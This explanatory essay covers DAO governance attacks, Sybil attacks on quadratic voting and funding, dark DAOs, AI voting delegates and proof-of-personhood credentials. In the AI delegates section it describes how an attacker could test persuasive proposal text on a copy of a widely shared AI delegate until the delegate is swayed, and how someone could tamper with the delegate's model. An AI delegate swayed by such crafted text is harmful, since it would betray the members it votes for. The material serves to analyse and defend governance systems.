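Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to keep a steady value. A proposal with two thirds of the votes could take effect 24 hours after submission, so that members could fix urgent problems. Newly acquired tokens counted in votes immediately, according to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025).

The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker deposited some of Beanstalk's own tokens to gain the right to make a proposal.
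2. The attacker submitted a proposal that looked like a donation to Ukraine but would hand over the project's funds. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) describes this disguise.
3. After the 24 hours, on April 17, 2022, the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. A flash loan needs no security, because the borrower takes and repays it within one blockchain transaction. If the repayment fails, the whole transaction is cancelled.
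4. In that same transaction, the attacker used the loan to get a two-thirds majority, passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loan.

*Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, by the security company CertiK, puts the total loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), by the project's developers, Beanstalk Farms, puts the stolen user assets at about $77 million, excluding Beanstalk's own tokens. After the attack, Beanstalk gave a group of people the power to approve or block changes, so a vote alone could no longer move money.

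Under the cost condition for a Sybil attack, an attacker pays for each identity. Here the attacker paid only the fee for a loan that lasted a few seconds. No one else had a chance to respond, because the attacker gained the majority and used it in the same transaction.

### Compound's Proposal 289, 2024

A flash loan would not work on Compound because the software fixes each voter's weight before voting starts. An attacker can still buy tokens in advance or borrow them for longer.

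In May 2024 a large trader known as Humpy made a proposal to Compound, which members rejected by 710,978 votes to 95,865. A later one, Proposal 279, got only 118,530 votes in favour. Proposal 289, dated July 24, was a plan to move 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, from Compound into a vault controlled by Humpy's group, the Golden Boys. Members again posted warnings on the forum. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) suggests that some opponents may not have voted because they expected the proposal to get little support again.

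Proposal 289 passed on July 28 with 51.84 percent of the vote (Haig, *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack*). The count was 682,191 to 633,636, from only 57 addresses (Rekt, *The Humpy Dance*). The group had bought tokens on the open market (The Block, *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*, 2024). *On Exercising Governance Power* identified 29 linked addresses that voted or delegated votes, none of which had taken part in Compound's votes before. Using so many addresses may have made the group's size harder to see.

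Humpy had also borrowed 118,089 COMP from Compound's own lending service. If all of those tokens were used to vote for the proposal, it would have lost by about 69,500 votes without them.

Buying votes in this way is less expensive than it looks, because the buyer keeps the tokens. If the supporters had owned all 682,191 tokens and kept the 499,000 for themselves, they would have profited unless the scandal cut the price of COMP by more than 42 percent. The extra tokens would also have exceeded the 400,000 votes in favour that a proposal needs, making the next vote easier to win.

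The transfer never went through. According to Unchained's *Compound Governance Attackers Agree to Cancel Proposal in Exchange for Staking Product*, the Golden Boys agreed within days to withdraw the proposal in return for a new product that would pay COMP holders. The vote had followed Compound's rules, though critics called the episode an attack. *On Exercising Governance Power* lists seven other DAOs where something similar could happen, including Uniswap and Gitcoin.

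Neither the Beanstalk attack nor the Compound attack required AI. An agent could have watched for votes with low turnout or managed the 29 addresses, but people can do both, and each attacker's obstacle was a lack of tokens.

### Quadratic voting and quadratic funding

Token voting gives most of the power to the largest token holders, so some DAOs have looked for rules that give more weight to people and less to holdings. Under quadratic voting, V votes on one question cost V² credits. One vote costs 1 credit and ten cost 100, so a voter has to care a great deal about a question to buy many votes on it.

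This works only if each person has one account. If someone splits V votes over k identities, each identity casts V/k votes at a cost of (V/k)², and the total cost is

k × (V/k)² = V²/k.

A hundred votes cost 10,000 credits from one identity but only 100 credits from a hundred identities.

Some DAOs use a version of quadratic voting in which n tokens give √n votes. Splitting the tokens equally over k addresses multiplies the holder's votes by √k. For example, a holder of 256 tokens has 16 votes from one address, but 128 votes from 64 addresses with four tokens each.

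Quadratic funding applies the same idea to donations. A sponsor provides a pool of money and adds to what the public gives each project. If the donors give c₁, c₂ and so on, the uncapped match is

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)² − (c₁ + c₂ + …).

If one donor gives a project 100 units, the match is (√100)² − 100 = 0. If 100 people give one unit each, the match is 100² − 100 = 9,900. The formula rewards broad support, but a donor who splits 100 units equally among 100 false accounts gets the project the same match. Organisers scale matches down to fit a limited pool, so false donors take money from other projects.

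Gitcoin, which funds open-source software and other public projects, has used quadratic funding since 2019 and has repeatedly dealt with donors who split their gifts across several accounts. It built Gitcoin Passport, which scores an address on evidence that a real person uses it, such as links to established accounts on other services. An address with too low a score receives little or no matching funds. This makes extra identities harder to create, but an AI agent can keep a plausible account active for months, so such evidence is probably easier to produce than it was.

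Gitcoin also changed the formula. The match is a sum over pairs of donors. In the example, each of the 4,950 pairs among the 100 donors adds 2 units. Gitcoin's later formulas reduce what a pair adds if the two donors tend to support the same projects. Accounts that act together lose most of their extra weight, so the organisers don't need to know which accounts are fake. The drawback is that the reduction also applies to a real group of friends with shared tastes.

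False accounts can also matter under ordinary token voting when tokens are first handed out, although splitting tokens among more accounts afterwards gains no extra votes. New projects often give free tokens to addresses that have used their service, and some people run many addresses to collect more. If each active address gets 500 tokens, someone with 1,000 addresses gets 500,000. AI agents are well suited to running these addresses, since qualifying usually means using a service in an ordinary way for some time.

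### Voting-bloc entropy

Counting addresses, or even owners, is a poor way to measure how widely power is spread in a DAO. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) proposed voting-bloc entropy instead. It groups voters whose interests align across a series of votes, treats each group as one voter, and measures how evenly tokens are spread across the groups.

In its simplest form, the measure depends only on the largest bloc. If that bloc holds a share s of all tokens, the entropy is

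−log₂ s,

and a higher number means that power is more widely spread. Take ten members with 10 percent of the tokens each:

| Situation | Largest bloc | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten have different interests | 10% | 3.32 |
| One of them splits their tokens over 50 addresses | 10% | 3.32 |
| Four of them always want the same outcome | 40% | 1.32 |
| Seven of them use delegates that run the same model and vote alike | 70% | 0.51 |

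A measure based on accounts would rise when the member splits their tokens, and would miss the change in the last two rows. It would also miss bribery, because token balances don't change even if 80 percent of a DAO's voters have taken a bribe, as the measure's developers point out in a CoinDesk article (2024).

Delegates that share a model don't always form a bloc. If members give their delegates different instructions, and the delegates follow them, their votes may differ as much as the members do. But where the instructions don't cover an issue, the model chooses in the same way for everyone, for the same reasons that a shared chatbot gives correlated advice.

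Members who never vote count as one bloc because they all have too little interest in the outcome to take part. Fábrega and colleagues call this bloc the "inactivity whale", after the slang for a very large holder. They show that delegation usually makes a DAO less centralised if the inactive tokens go to several delegates with different interests. Suppose instead that 80 percent of the tokens are inactive and their owners all switch to delegates that run one model and vote alike. The largest bloc holds 80 percent before and after, so the entropy stays at 0.32, even though that bloc had no influence before and now decides every vote. For AI delegates, entropy therefore has to be read together with turnout.

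Nobody can observe voters' interests directly, so researchers estimate them from past votes. Fábrega and colleagues tested this method on Uniswap, which holds an informal vote to build agreement before the binding one. As they expected, votes were more alike in the binding round. Entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.66, which corresponds to the largest bloc growing from about 58 percent to about 63 percent.

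Past votes reveal little about blocs when most proposals are uncontroversial. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* reports that 92 percent of the votes cast by Compound's members were in favour. In such a record, agents running on the same model would look much like other voters, and could still vote together against the rest on the first divisive proposal. Fábrega and colleagues suggest giving less weight to popular proposals, but that leaves less data for detecting a bloc.

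### Dark DAOs

In some DAOs, token holders can openly sell their votes on marketplaces. Secret ballots make vote buying difficult in traditional elections because the buyer can't check how the seller voted. Most DAO votes are public, so software can release the payment once the vote appears.

A dark DAO is a hidden market for votes. A member places the key that controls their account inside protected hardware, which runs a program that neither the member nor the buyer can alter. The member can still use the account normally, but in the votes they have sold, the program votes as the buyer wants and pays the member. To everyone else, the account looks the same as before.

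As with other bought votes, checks on accounts don't help, because each account belongs to a different real person. A secret ballot alone doesn't help either, because the buyer doesn't need to see the vote if the program casts it.

Austgen and colleagues built a working prototype of a vote-buying pool for votes on Snapshot. Joining cost the seller less than a cent in fees. They also showed that such a pool could undo quadratic voting even with perfect identity checks. Someone with 256 tokens could lend four to each of 63 real people. The program would force their accounts to vote as instructed and return the tokens. The holder would then have eight times as many votes, the same gain as from splitting the tokens among 64 false addresses.

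In theory, bribery can also cost almost nothing. Suppose 1,001 voters each prefer "yes", and a buyer offers each of them one cent to vote "no", plus a large sum if their vote is decisive. Each voter is better off accepting, whatever the others do. If they all accept, "no" wins 1,001 to 0, so no single vote is decisive and the buyer pays only $10.01. This requires everyone to trust that the buyer would pay the large sum if it were owed, which a dark DAO could guarantee.

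Austgen and colleagues did not consider dark DAOs a present threat. Most DAOs are so concentrated that a briber can make a deal with a few large holders. The danger grows as voting power spreads out, because winning a vote then means bribing many small holders. Once formed, a dark DAO could also do damage without winning a vote, since the target DAO's members couldn't tell how many votes it controlled.

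Ballots are harder to keep secret when votes are weighted by tokens than when each person has one vote. If three members hold 5, 3 and 1 tokens and the published result is 6 to 3, anyone can work out that the holder of 3 voted alone. *B-Privacy* (2025) reports that such deductions revealed individual choices in real DAO votes. The paper proposes slightly altering the published totals without changing the winner. On proposals where at least five voters would have had to switch to change the outcome, this made bribery about four times as costly on average. The change made little difference in most real votes because a few holders dominated them.

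### AI delegates

DAO members who don't have time to read every proposal could let an AI agent vote for them. Capponi and colleagues ran the largest test of this so far, in which an agent cast simulated votes on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The agent read each proposal, the forum discussion, the votes already cast and market data, then chose the option it judged best for the DAO's long-term growth.

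It chose the winning option 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent for the average regular voter. Much of this success came from easy cases, since the winning option had an average of 94 percent of the votes. The gap between the agent and people was also smaller when Capponi and colleagues compared them on the same types of proposal:

| Type of proposal | Number | People who agreed with the outcome | Agent's agreement with the outcome |
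|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, proposes a change | 2,553 | 94% | 99% |
| Two options, no change | 398 | 61% | 64% |
| More options, proposes a change | 360 | 83% | 89% |
| More options, no change | 71 | 42% | 36% |

The votes in which an extra delegate could matter are the close ones. On the 156 proposals where the winner had no more than 60 percent of the votes, the agent agreed with the outcome 54 percent of the time. On those with two options, it agreed 58 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance.

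On these close votes, the agent sided with an average of 67 percent of the voters but only 45 percent of the tokens. It was closer to the ordinary member than to the large holders, and people who think large holders have too much power might welcome that. There is no sign that it made better decisions than people did. The price of the DAO's token rose about half the time after the outcomes the agent favoured, much as it did after the outcomes members chose.

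Agreement with the winning side is also an odd standard for a delegate, because a member who holds a minority view wants a delegate to vote for that view even when it will lose. To test whether an agent does this, researchers would have to compare its votes with those of the person it acts for, which Capponi and colleagues did not do.

#### NEAR and Buterin's proposal

Near Foundation, the organisation behind the NEAR blockchain, has planned to introduce AI in stages. Its *AI Governance Product Roadmap* starts with a dashboard that evaluates proposals, followed in early 2026 by a delegate that votes according to those evaluations, and then by an agent that manages committee membership. The foundation released an early version of the dashboard, but the roadmap doesn't show that the delegate has cast any votes.

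The plan was to build one delegate that anyone could copy and adjust. An earlier version, Near Foundation's *[Draft] AI Governance Product Roadmap*, described a set of standard personalities that members could tune into "digital twins" of themselves. If most members leave the settings alone, a few personalities will cast most of the votes. Proposal authors could also run their drafts through the dashboard before submission. This should improve honest proposals, but it would also let a dishonest author keep rewriting until the text met the delegate's voting criteria.

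In January 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, the blockchain most popular with DAOs, called token voting inefficient and easy to capture (The Block, *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*, 2026). A month later he proposed giving each member a personal model that would learn their values, vote on thousands of routine decisions and pass the important ones to them (Rodrigues, 2026). Cryptography and protected hardware would keep the votes private and make them harder to buy. Dark DAOs also run on that hardware, so the protection depends on who controls the program inside it.

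*QOC DAO* (2025) describes a final stage with no human voters. Software would create agents from profiles of the DAO's stakeholders and accept their combined verdict as the decision. Whoever writes the profiles would then have much the same power as a firm that chooses which invented characters comment on a tax rule.

#### Whether AI delegates would help

The case for AI delegates is strongest where almost nobody votes. Compound's Proposal 289 passed by 48,555 votes, so agents voting for inactive members could have defeated it with slightly more votes than that, or about $2.3 million worth of COMP. Agents don't get tired of reading proposals, and they don't assume that a third attempt will fail because the first two did. They could also check whether a proposal's code matches its description, which might have exposed the Beanstalk proposal described as a donation to Ukraine.

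Most proposals pass easily, so a high rate of agreement with past outcomes doesn't show that an agent would recognize the rare harmful one. If many delegates run the same model, an attacker has to deceive it only once. An attacker exploiting low turnout still needs tokens, but a persuasive text might be enough to sway a widely used AI delegate, and the attacker can test any number of drafts on a copy of the model. Droll et al., who plan to build an AI system that helps members delegate, warn that someone could tamper with the model and members would have no way to tell. They also warn that rewards for voting could undermine fair representation. An agent makes it easy to collect such rewards without thinking about the proposals.

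BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* agrees with Buterin about apathy and social pressure but argues that people should keep the vote and have better privacy. BeTrueCore promotes its own voting system, and privacy does little for members who don't vote because they lack time. The objection is stronger for the few decisions that matter, which Buterin's design would also leave to people. Much then depends on whether the agent can recognise those decisions. It might well mistake a proposal disguised as a small donation for a routine one.

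On NEAR's forum, one commenter replied to the roadmap that it was too early to give an agent much voting power and suggested limiting how much members could delegate to it. Such a limit would have to cover all copies of the agent together, or members could get around it by delegating to different copies.

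## How proof of personhood works

Proof of personhood is a way to show that an account belongs to a human who holds no other account in that system, ideally without revealing who the human is. A personhood credential is a digital certificate that provides this proof, and its issuer gives each person only one. If the consultation on the tax rule accepted only comments that came with a credential, an agent without access to one could not comment. A lobbyist could comment only once, and a café owner could criticise the tax authorities without giving her name.

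More familiar checks each leave something out:

| Check | What passing shows | Example that passes | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Someone or something solved a puzzle | A lobbyist who opens a thousand accounts by hand | One account per person |
| Login | The user controls an existing account | An agent with the password to one of its owner's 300 accounts | A human, and one account per person |
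| Age check | The user is old enough | An adult with ten accounts | One account per person |
| Identification | Who the user is | A café owner who uploads her passport | Anonymity |

A person can have a valid credential and still fail other checks. A 15-year-old would fail an age check, and a tourist has no vote in a local referendum. An institution that restricts eligibility needs further evidence, such as a certificate of residence.

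*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) sets two requirements for a proof-of-personhood system. The issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to trace or link what the holder does with it, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records. National identity systems usually don't meet the privacy requirement. Estonia's identity card, for example, lets people sign contracts online but isn't meant to hide who signed.

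Adler and colleagues based the proposal on the belief that AI could not pass as a human offline or break strong cryptography. Getting a credential should therefore require an in-person step, which can be one the person has already completed, such as applying for a passport.

Each issuer limits a person to one credential, so a website that accepts three issuers lets one person open three accounts. Adler and colleagues still prefer several issuers to a single one, which would have too much power over who can take part. Three accounts are of little use to someone who wants to run thousands, but they can change the result of a count. In the consultation with 20,000 responses split 60 to 40, 1,334 people with three credentials each could supply the 4,001 entries needed to reverse the result. A website can reduce the overlap by choosing issuers that serve different people, such as two states that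 each enrol only their own residents.

Every issuer needs a way to tell whether an applicant has enrolled before. The main options are to gather everyone at the same time, measure their bodies, ask people who know them, or check their documents.

### Gatherings in person

*An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms* (Ford and Strauss, 2008) proposed "pseudonym parties", which relied on the fact that a person can be in only one place at a time. Borge and colleagues introduced the term "proof of personhood" for this approach in 2017. They wanted to give each person, rather than each computer, an equal say in running a cryptocurrency.

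In a simple version of proof of personhood, everyone who wants a credential enters a hall by noon. The organisers close the doors and give each person one token on the way out, without asking for a name. Other halls do the same at the same hour, so nobody can attend two. This meets Douceur's condition that a system test all its participants simultaneously. Because the test requires physical presence instead of computing power, an attacker with 500 times as much computing power as an honest participant doesn't get any more tokens.

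The organisers are the weak point because they could give out 1,000 tokens when only 200 people attend, and the other halls would have no easy way to find out. Encointer, a cryptocurrency project, tries to prevent this by assigning participants to small groups that meet at the same time in randomly chosen places and confirm who is there.

Suppose participants are randomly assigned to groups of ten, and each group decides by majority who was present. If 10 percent of participants are conspiring, they will have a majority in about one group in 6,800, but if 30 percent are, that rises to about one in 21. Random assignment therefore protects well against a small conspiracy but much less well against a large one.

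Gatherings also exclude people who can't travel or who work at the scheduled time. Idena, another cryptocurrency project, avoids travel by having everyone solve puzzles online in the same two minutes, which leaves one person too little time to solve them for many accounts. Holding the test at the same time for everyone is a reliable limit only if the task requires physical presence, because someone with a hundred capable AI agents could have them all solve online puzzles at once.

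### Biometrics and World's iris scans

A biometric system measures a lasting physical feature and compares it with those of everyone already enrolled. The best-known example is World, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. (Two of the three corresponding authors of *Personhood credentials* worked at OpenAI, though the paper endorses no particular system.)

Enrolment works roughly as follows:

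1. The applicant's phone creates a pair of cryptographic keys, one private and one public.
2. A spherical camera called the Orb photographs the applicant's face and irises. Software on the device checks that a living person is in front of it.
3. The Orb converts the iris images into an iris code, which INSS's *The Orb's Eye* describes as 12,800 digits long.
4. The system compares the code with those of everyone enrolled. If none is too similar, it accepts the applicant and ties the public key to the new code, as Worldcoin explains in its white paper.
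5. The Orb encrypts the images and sends them to the applicant's phone, according to the company's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*.

World says it has no need to keep the images, but the system has to keep a code derived from every enrolled eye to recognise someone who comes back. *Inside World ID*, notes on a talk about the system, reports that World protects these codes with multi-party computation, which lets several computers compare data jointly without any of them having access to all of it.

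People can verify themselves for a credential called a World ID by visiting an Orb, taking a selfie or showing an official document, and each company that uses World ID chooses which level to require, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). A poll that accepted selfies would get much weaker evidence than one that required an Orb visit, because AI can generate a convincing selfie of a person who doesn't exist.

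Eightco (2026), which has invested in World, reported that more than 39 million people had joined World's network by July 2026 and that an Orb had verified more than 18 million of them. World's goal in 2021 was to reach a billion people by 2023. Protos' *World Network is still 988 million sign-ups short* (2025) counted 11.64 million verified people in about March 2025, after eight months of growth at 705,000 a month. Growth has since averaged about 400,000 a month. At that rate, reaching a billion verified people would take about 200 more years.

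World also offers a service for video calls, which shows how checking that someone is human differs from counting people. According to Torpey's *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026), the service compares the Orb's image of the user with a live selfie and the video feed. A match puts a "Human" badge on the call for 24 hours by default. The badge helps to expose someone who impersonates a colleague, but participants don't need to know whether the colleague holds a second account.

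#### False matches

Two images of the same iris are rarely identical, so the software measures the share of digits that differ between two codes and counts them as a match if the share is below a threshold. The share is nearly always between 0.4 and 0.5 for different eyes, according to *Quick Primer*, a guide to iris recognition on the University of Cambridge's website.

Occasionally, two people's codes are similar enough to match by chance. Let f be the probability of this in one comparison, called the false match rate, and let N be the number of people enrolled. The system compares a newcomer with all N, so the chance of wrongly refusing the newcomer is

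1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, or approximately Nf when Nf is small.

With a billion people enrolled and a false match rate of one in a trillion, this is 10⁹ × 10⁻¹² = 0.001. The system would wrongly refuse about one newcomer in a thousand. Adding up these chances from the first person to the Nth gives a total of about fN²/2 wrongful refusals:

| People enrolled | Chance of wrongly refusing the next newcomer | Total wrongly refused so far |
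|---|---|---|
| 18 million | 1 in 56,000 | About 160 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | About 500,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 125 | About 32 million |

A biometric system compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the number enrolled. This makes faces a poor basis for a large system. Good face recognition software makes about one false match per 1,000 comparisons of different people. At that rate, it is more likely than not to mistake at least two people in a group of 38 for the same person.

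Operators can make false matches rarer by lowering the threshold. *Quick Primer* puts the false match rate at one in a billion when the codes differ in 30 percent of their digits, and notes that slightly lower thresholds reduce it enormously. With a billion people enrolled, a one-in-a-billion rate would make the system wrongly refuse 63 percent of newcomers. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* cautions that some published rates already allow for the size of the database, so multiplying them by the number of people enrolled would count the size twice. The one-in-a-trillion rate in the table is for a single comparison, so multiplying it is correct.

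A stricter threshold also makes the system more likely to miss people who are already enrolled and give them a second credential. In a 2013 evaluation, NIST, the US standards agency, found that some programs searching 1.6 million people missed fewer than 1.5 percent of matches using one eye, and about half as many using both. At a miss rate of 0.75 percent, about 7,500 of every million people who tried to enrol again would succeed. A single attacker who needed 4,001 extra credentials would have to arrange more than half a million visits. Newer software may miss fewer matches, but misses may be concentrated among people whose eyes are hard to photograph, and those people would need far fewer attempts.

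There is strong evidence that irises differ enough to tell people apart. In *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons*, Daugman (2005) compared 632,500 images from a border-control programme that used his own algorithms, and found a false match rate below one in 200 billion. Daugman (2023) concluded from data on 1.2 trillion comparisons by the US standards agency that a person's two irises contain enough information to distinguish everyone in the world. However, 1.2 trillion comparisons can barely test a false match rate of one in a trillion, because at that rate they should produce only about one false match.

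*Defining Security Limits in Biometrics* (Durbet, Grollemund and colleagues, 2025) gives a less optimistic view of biometrics in general. It found that current systems are not secure enough against an impostor who tries to match anyone in the database, and that chance matches become a serious problem as databases grow. The impostor matters less for proof of personhood, because a newcomer who matches someone already enrolled is refused a credential. But chance matches cause the wrongful refusals in the table, and a system that expects them needs a way for people to appeal.

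### Vouching

An issuer can also ask people who already have credentials to vouch for newcomers. BrightID users connect with people they know, and the system analyses these connections to identify who is likely to be a unique person. Proof of Humanity, a registry on the Ethereum blockchain, requires each applicant to provide a video, a deposit and the support of a registered member. Anyone can challenge an application, and an applicant who loses the challenge can lose the deposit.

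Adler and colleagues consider vouching strong evidence that a person exists but weak evidence that they have only one credential. Someone can get one credential through colleagues and another through a choir. If the two groups don't know each other, the system counts that person twice even if everyone who vouches is telling the truth. The defences based on friendships also worked poorly with separate communities, but their error was to classify real people as fake.

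Proof of Humanity's videos let people check whether the same face appears in two applications. But 20,000 members make about 200 million pairs of faces to compare, and software with a false match rate of one in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 200,000 of them. AI also makes the videos less reliable, because one applicant can generate a different face for each application. Vouching is therefore strongest when members have met the applicant in person, but requiring this makes the system harder to join for anyone who doesn't know a member.

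### Official documents

Many governments already try to give each resident only one tax number or identity card, and a personhood system can build on that. The issuer checks the document, marks its number as used, and issues a credential that doesn't contain the holder's name. Adler and colleagues give the example of a state that offers a credential to everyone with a tax number, and mention British Columbia's Person Credential as a relevant existing project.

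Proof of personhood based on identity documents is only as reliable as the documents. Someone with two countries' passports could get two credentials from an issuer that accepts both. About 850 million people have no official identity document. Passports and some national identity cards contain a chip with data signed by the government, so a phone can check that they are genuine. Many US identity cards have no such chip, so applicants have to send photographs or video, which AI can fake. A government that wanted to sway its own consultation could also issue genuine documents to citizens who don't exist.

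The European Union's digital identity wallet could make document-based credentials available across its member states. The wallet is an optional phone app that stores digital versions of documents such as identity cards, driving licences and education records. Residents and businesses will be able to use it to identify themselves or confirm a particular fact, with the information backed by official registers.

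The EU required every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by December 24, 2026. In mid-September, only three of the 27 had done so, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). On December 2, a senior Latvian official said practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission was still working on the rules for certifying wallets, which may be why the official did not count the three early ones.

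The EU's digital identity wallet won't automatically provide proof of personhood when it arrives. Its main purpose is to prove someone's identity or a fact about them. EU law also requires it to support pseudonyms, but a pseudonym only hides a name. To count people, a website needs to know that each person can use only one pseudonym in a given vote. Digital rights groups also worry that the wallet could make people easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

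### How a credential stays anonymous

Once an issuer has enrolled each person only once, cryptography can let them use their credentials without showing whose they are. Adler and colleagues outline one way to do this. Suppose a café owner enrols with her tax number and later comments on the tax rule:

1. Her phone creates a private key k, which is a large random number, and calculates a public key from it. Calculating the private key from the public one would take impossibly long.
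2. The issuer checks that nobody has enrolled with her tax number, marks the number as used and adds her public key to a list of valid keys. It doesn't need to record which key belongs to which number.
3. When she comments, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that she has the private key for one of the public keys on the list. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so the website doesn't learn which key is hers.
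4. Her phone also sends a nullifier, a code calculated as H(k, v). Here v is an identifier for this consultation, and H is a hash function, which turns any input into a code that nobody can feasibly turn back. The zero-knowledge proof also shows that the nullifier comes from the same private key.
5. The website stores the nullifier. If she comments again, her phone can only produce the same one, so the website notices the repeat and rejects it.

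In another consultation, v is different and so is her nullifier. Without k, nobody can tell that the two nullifiers came from the same person.

The nullifier has to be computed from the private key. If it were computed from the public key, the issuer could calculate the nullifier for every key on the list and see which one matched her comment. The proof also has to show that the nullifier came from her private key, or she could send a new random code each time and comment as often as she liked.

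A website that uses the same v for all its votes can ban someone who breaks the rules, but it can also link everything that person does there. If v changes with each vote, each person's votes stay separate, but the website can no longer use the nullifiers to keep a banned person out.

#### A zero-knowledge proof in small numbers

A method devised by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr shows how someone can prove that they know a private key without revealing it. Everyone knows a number g and a prime number, and all results are remainders after division by that prime. The public key is y = gᵏ. The phone and the website then exchange three messages:

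1. The phone picks a random secret r and sends t = gʳ.
2. The website replies with a random number c.
3. The phone sends s = r + ck, and the website checks that gˢ = t × yᶜ.

For example, if g = 2, the prime is 23 and the private key is k = 7, then the public key is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. If r = 5, then t is 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9. If the website sends c = 3, the phone replies with s = 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. The website calculates 2²⁶ and 9 × 13³, and accepts because both leave a remainder of 16.

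The website can't work out k from the answer s because it doesn't know r. Real systems also reduce s to a remainder, so that its size reveals nothing. Someone who doesn't know k can guess c in advance and prepare an answer that is correct for that one value, but in real systems c has so many possible values that the chance of guessing correctly is negligible.

The café owner's phone can hide which key is hers by running this exchange for every key on the list. For the keys that aren't hers, it picks the values of c in advance and prepares fake answers. The website then sends one number that all the values of c must add up to. That number determines the value of c for her own key, which the phone can answer only with her private key. The website receives a correct answer for every key and can't tell which one was made with a private key.

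This proof gets longer as the list grows, so large systems arrange the keys in a tree. Each point in the tree is a hash of the two points below it, and the phone proves that a path leads from its key to the top. The path would have 25 steps for World's 18 million Orb-verified users and only 30 for a billion people. World's original protocol used Semaphore, an open-source system for proving group membership anonymously.

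#### Lost keys and other traces

Privacy makes it harder to replace a lost credential. If the café owner loses her phone and the issuer hasn't recorded which key was hers, the issuer can't cancel the old key before giving her a new one. It must either refuse her a new key or risk her having two. Adler and colleagues suggest credentials that expire soon, so that a lost one is a problem only briefly. But if she gets a new key while the consultation is open, her nullifier changes and she can comment again. The website can prevent this by accepting only keys that were on the list when the consultation opened, though this shuts out anyone who enrols or replaces a key after that.

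The latest version of World ID, released in April 2026, lets users replace their keys, recover their accounts and use several devices, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. The new version also creates a one-time code for each verification, so that websites can't track a user by comparing codes. In a vote, any system that lets people replace keys has to link the nullifier to something that stays the same when the key changes, or people will be able to vote again with a new key.

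Cryptography also can't hide what people reveal in other ways. A website may identify the café owner by her browser or internet address, or because her comment mentions the only café on her street.

#### If the cryptography fails

Adler and colleagues assumed that AI could not break the best cryptography, because nobody knew an efficient way to solve the mathematical problems behind it. That assumption is now less secure. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of December 5, 2026, announced that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether any personhood system uses them. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer US standards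 designed to resist quantum computers.

An attacker who could calculate private keys from public ones could vote in other people's names. They could also calculate everyone's nullifiers for past votes and find out which votes came from the same key. An attacker who could forge zero-knowledge proofs could invent voters, each with a new nullifier. Because real voters are anonymous too, the fakes would look just like them, and the forgery would be obvious only if there were more votes than keys on the list.

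Switching to newer cryptography would protect future votes but not the stored records of old ones. A website can reduce the risk to old records by deleting the nullifiers once the result is final, but a DAO that records them on a public blockchain can't delete them.

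## The argument for requiring proof of personhood

An institution that counts entries could refuse any entry that comes without a personhood credential. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The institution needs to count each person at most once.
2. Without proof of personhood, AI agents can cheaply outnumber people.
3. Detecting the agents will not be enough.
4. Each credential stays with one human, who controls its use.
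5. The requirement costs less than the harm it prevents.

If all five claims are true of an institution, it should require credentials. The claims can be true of one institution and false of another, and people disagree most about the last two.

### Counting, cost and detection

A poll that claims to describe 1,600 people needs responses from 1,600 different people. Charging for each entry instead of checking that entrants are different people would favour whoever has the most money. Buterin (2025), in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, points out that someone with ten times another person's resources can buy ten times the votes and also gains ten times as much from each vote, which makes voting worth a hundred times as much to them. US law gives no weight to the number of comments in a docket, so the need for different people applies only where institutions count entries,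 including where officials treat a docket as a referendum.

Extra identities cost almost nothing on an open form. At one cent each, the 4,001 entries needed to reverse the consultation of 20,000 would cost about $40. Opt-in panels are harder to get into, and nobody has identified a published poll whose result agents changed, but a few dozen accounts can be enough to change the result of some polls. The second premise is therefore well supported for open forms and plausible for panels.

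Detection has worked against crude attacks, such as the automated responses to the British vaping consultation. However, the survey tests that Zhang and colleagues used never caught the agent whose builder knew all the tests, and stricter tests also remove more real people. Detection therefore can't guarantee the result of a close count.

### Who controls a credential

A credential shows that a human passed the issuer's check, but not that the same human chose the vote cast with it. Ford's *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) warned that an attacker could hire gig workers to pass online checks such as the timed puzzles used by the cryptocurrency project Idena.

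#### Paid account holders on Idena

*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) examines Idena from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. The project was designed to give each person one account, one vote and one share of the rewards. To keep an account, its holder had to solve six picture puzzles every one to three weeks. The puzzles kept bots out during this period, and few people were quick enough to keep a second account. Each account earned cryptocurrency for each round of puzzles, often worth between $2 and $14.

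Operators began paying people to solve the puzzles while keeping the accounts' private keys and rewards. One Russian operator told Idena's team about more than 500 such people, and an Indonesian operator had over 1,400 paid accounts. Some operators altered Idena's software so that the people they paid never saw their keys. The median hourly income was about $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, so even a small reward could cover the wage and leave a profit.

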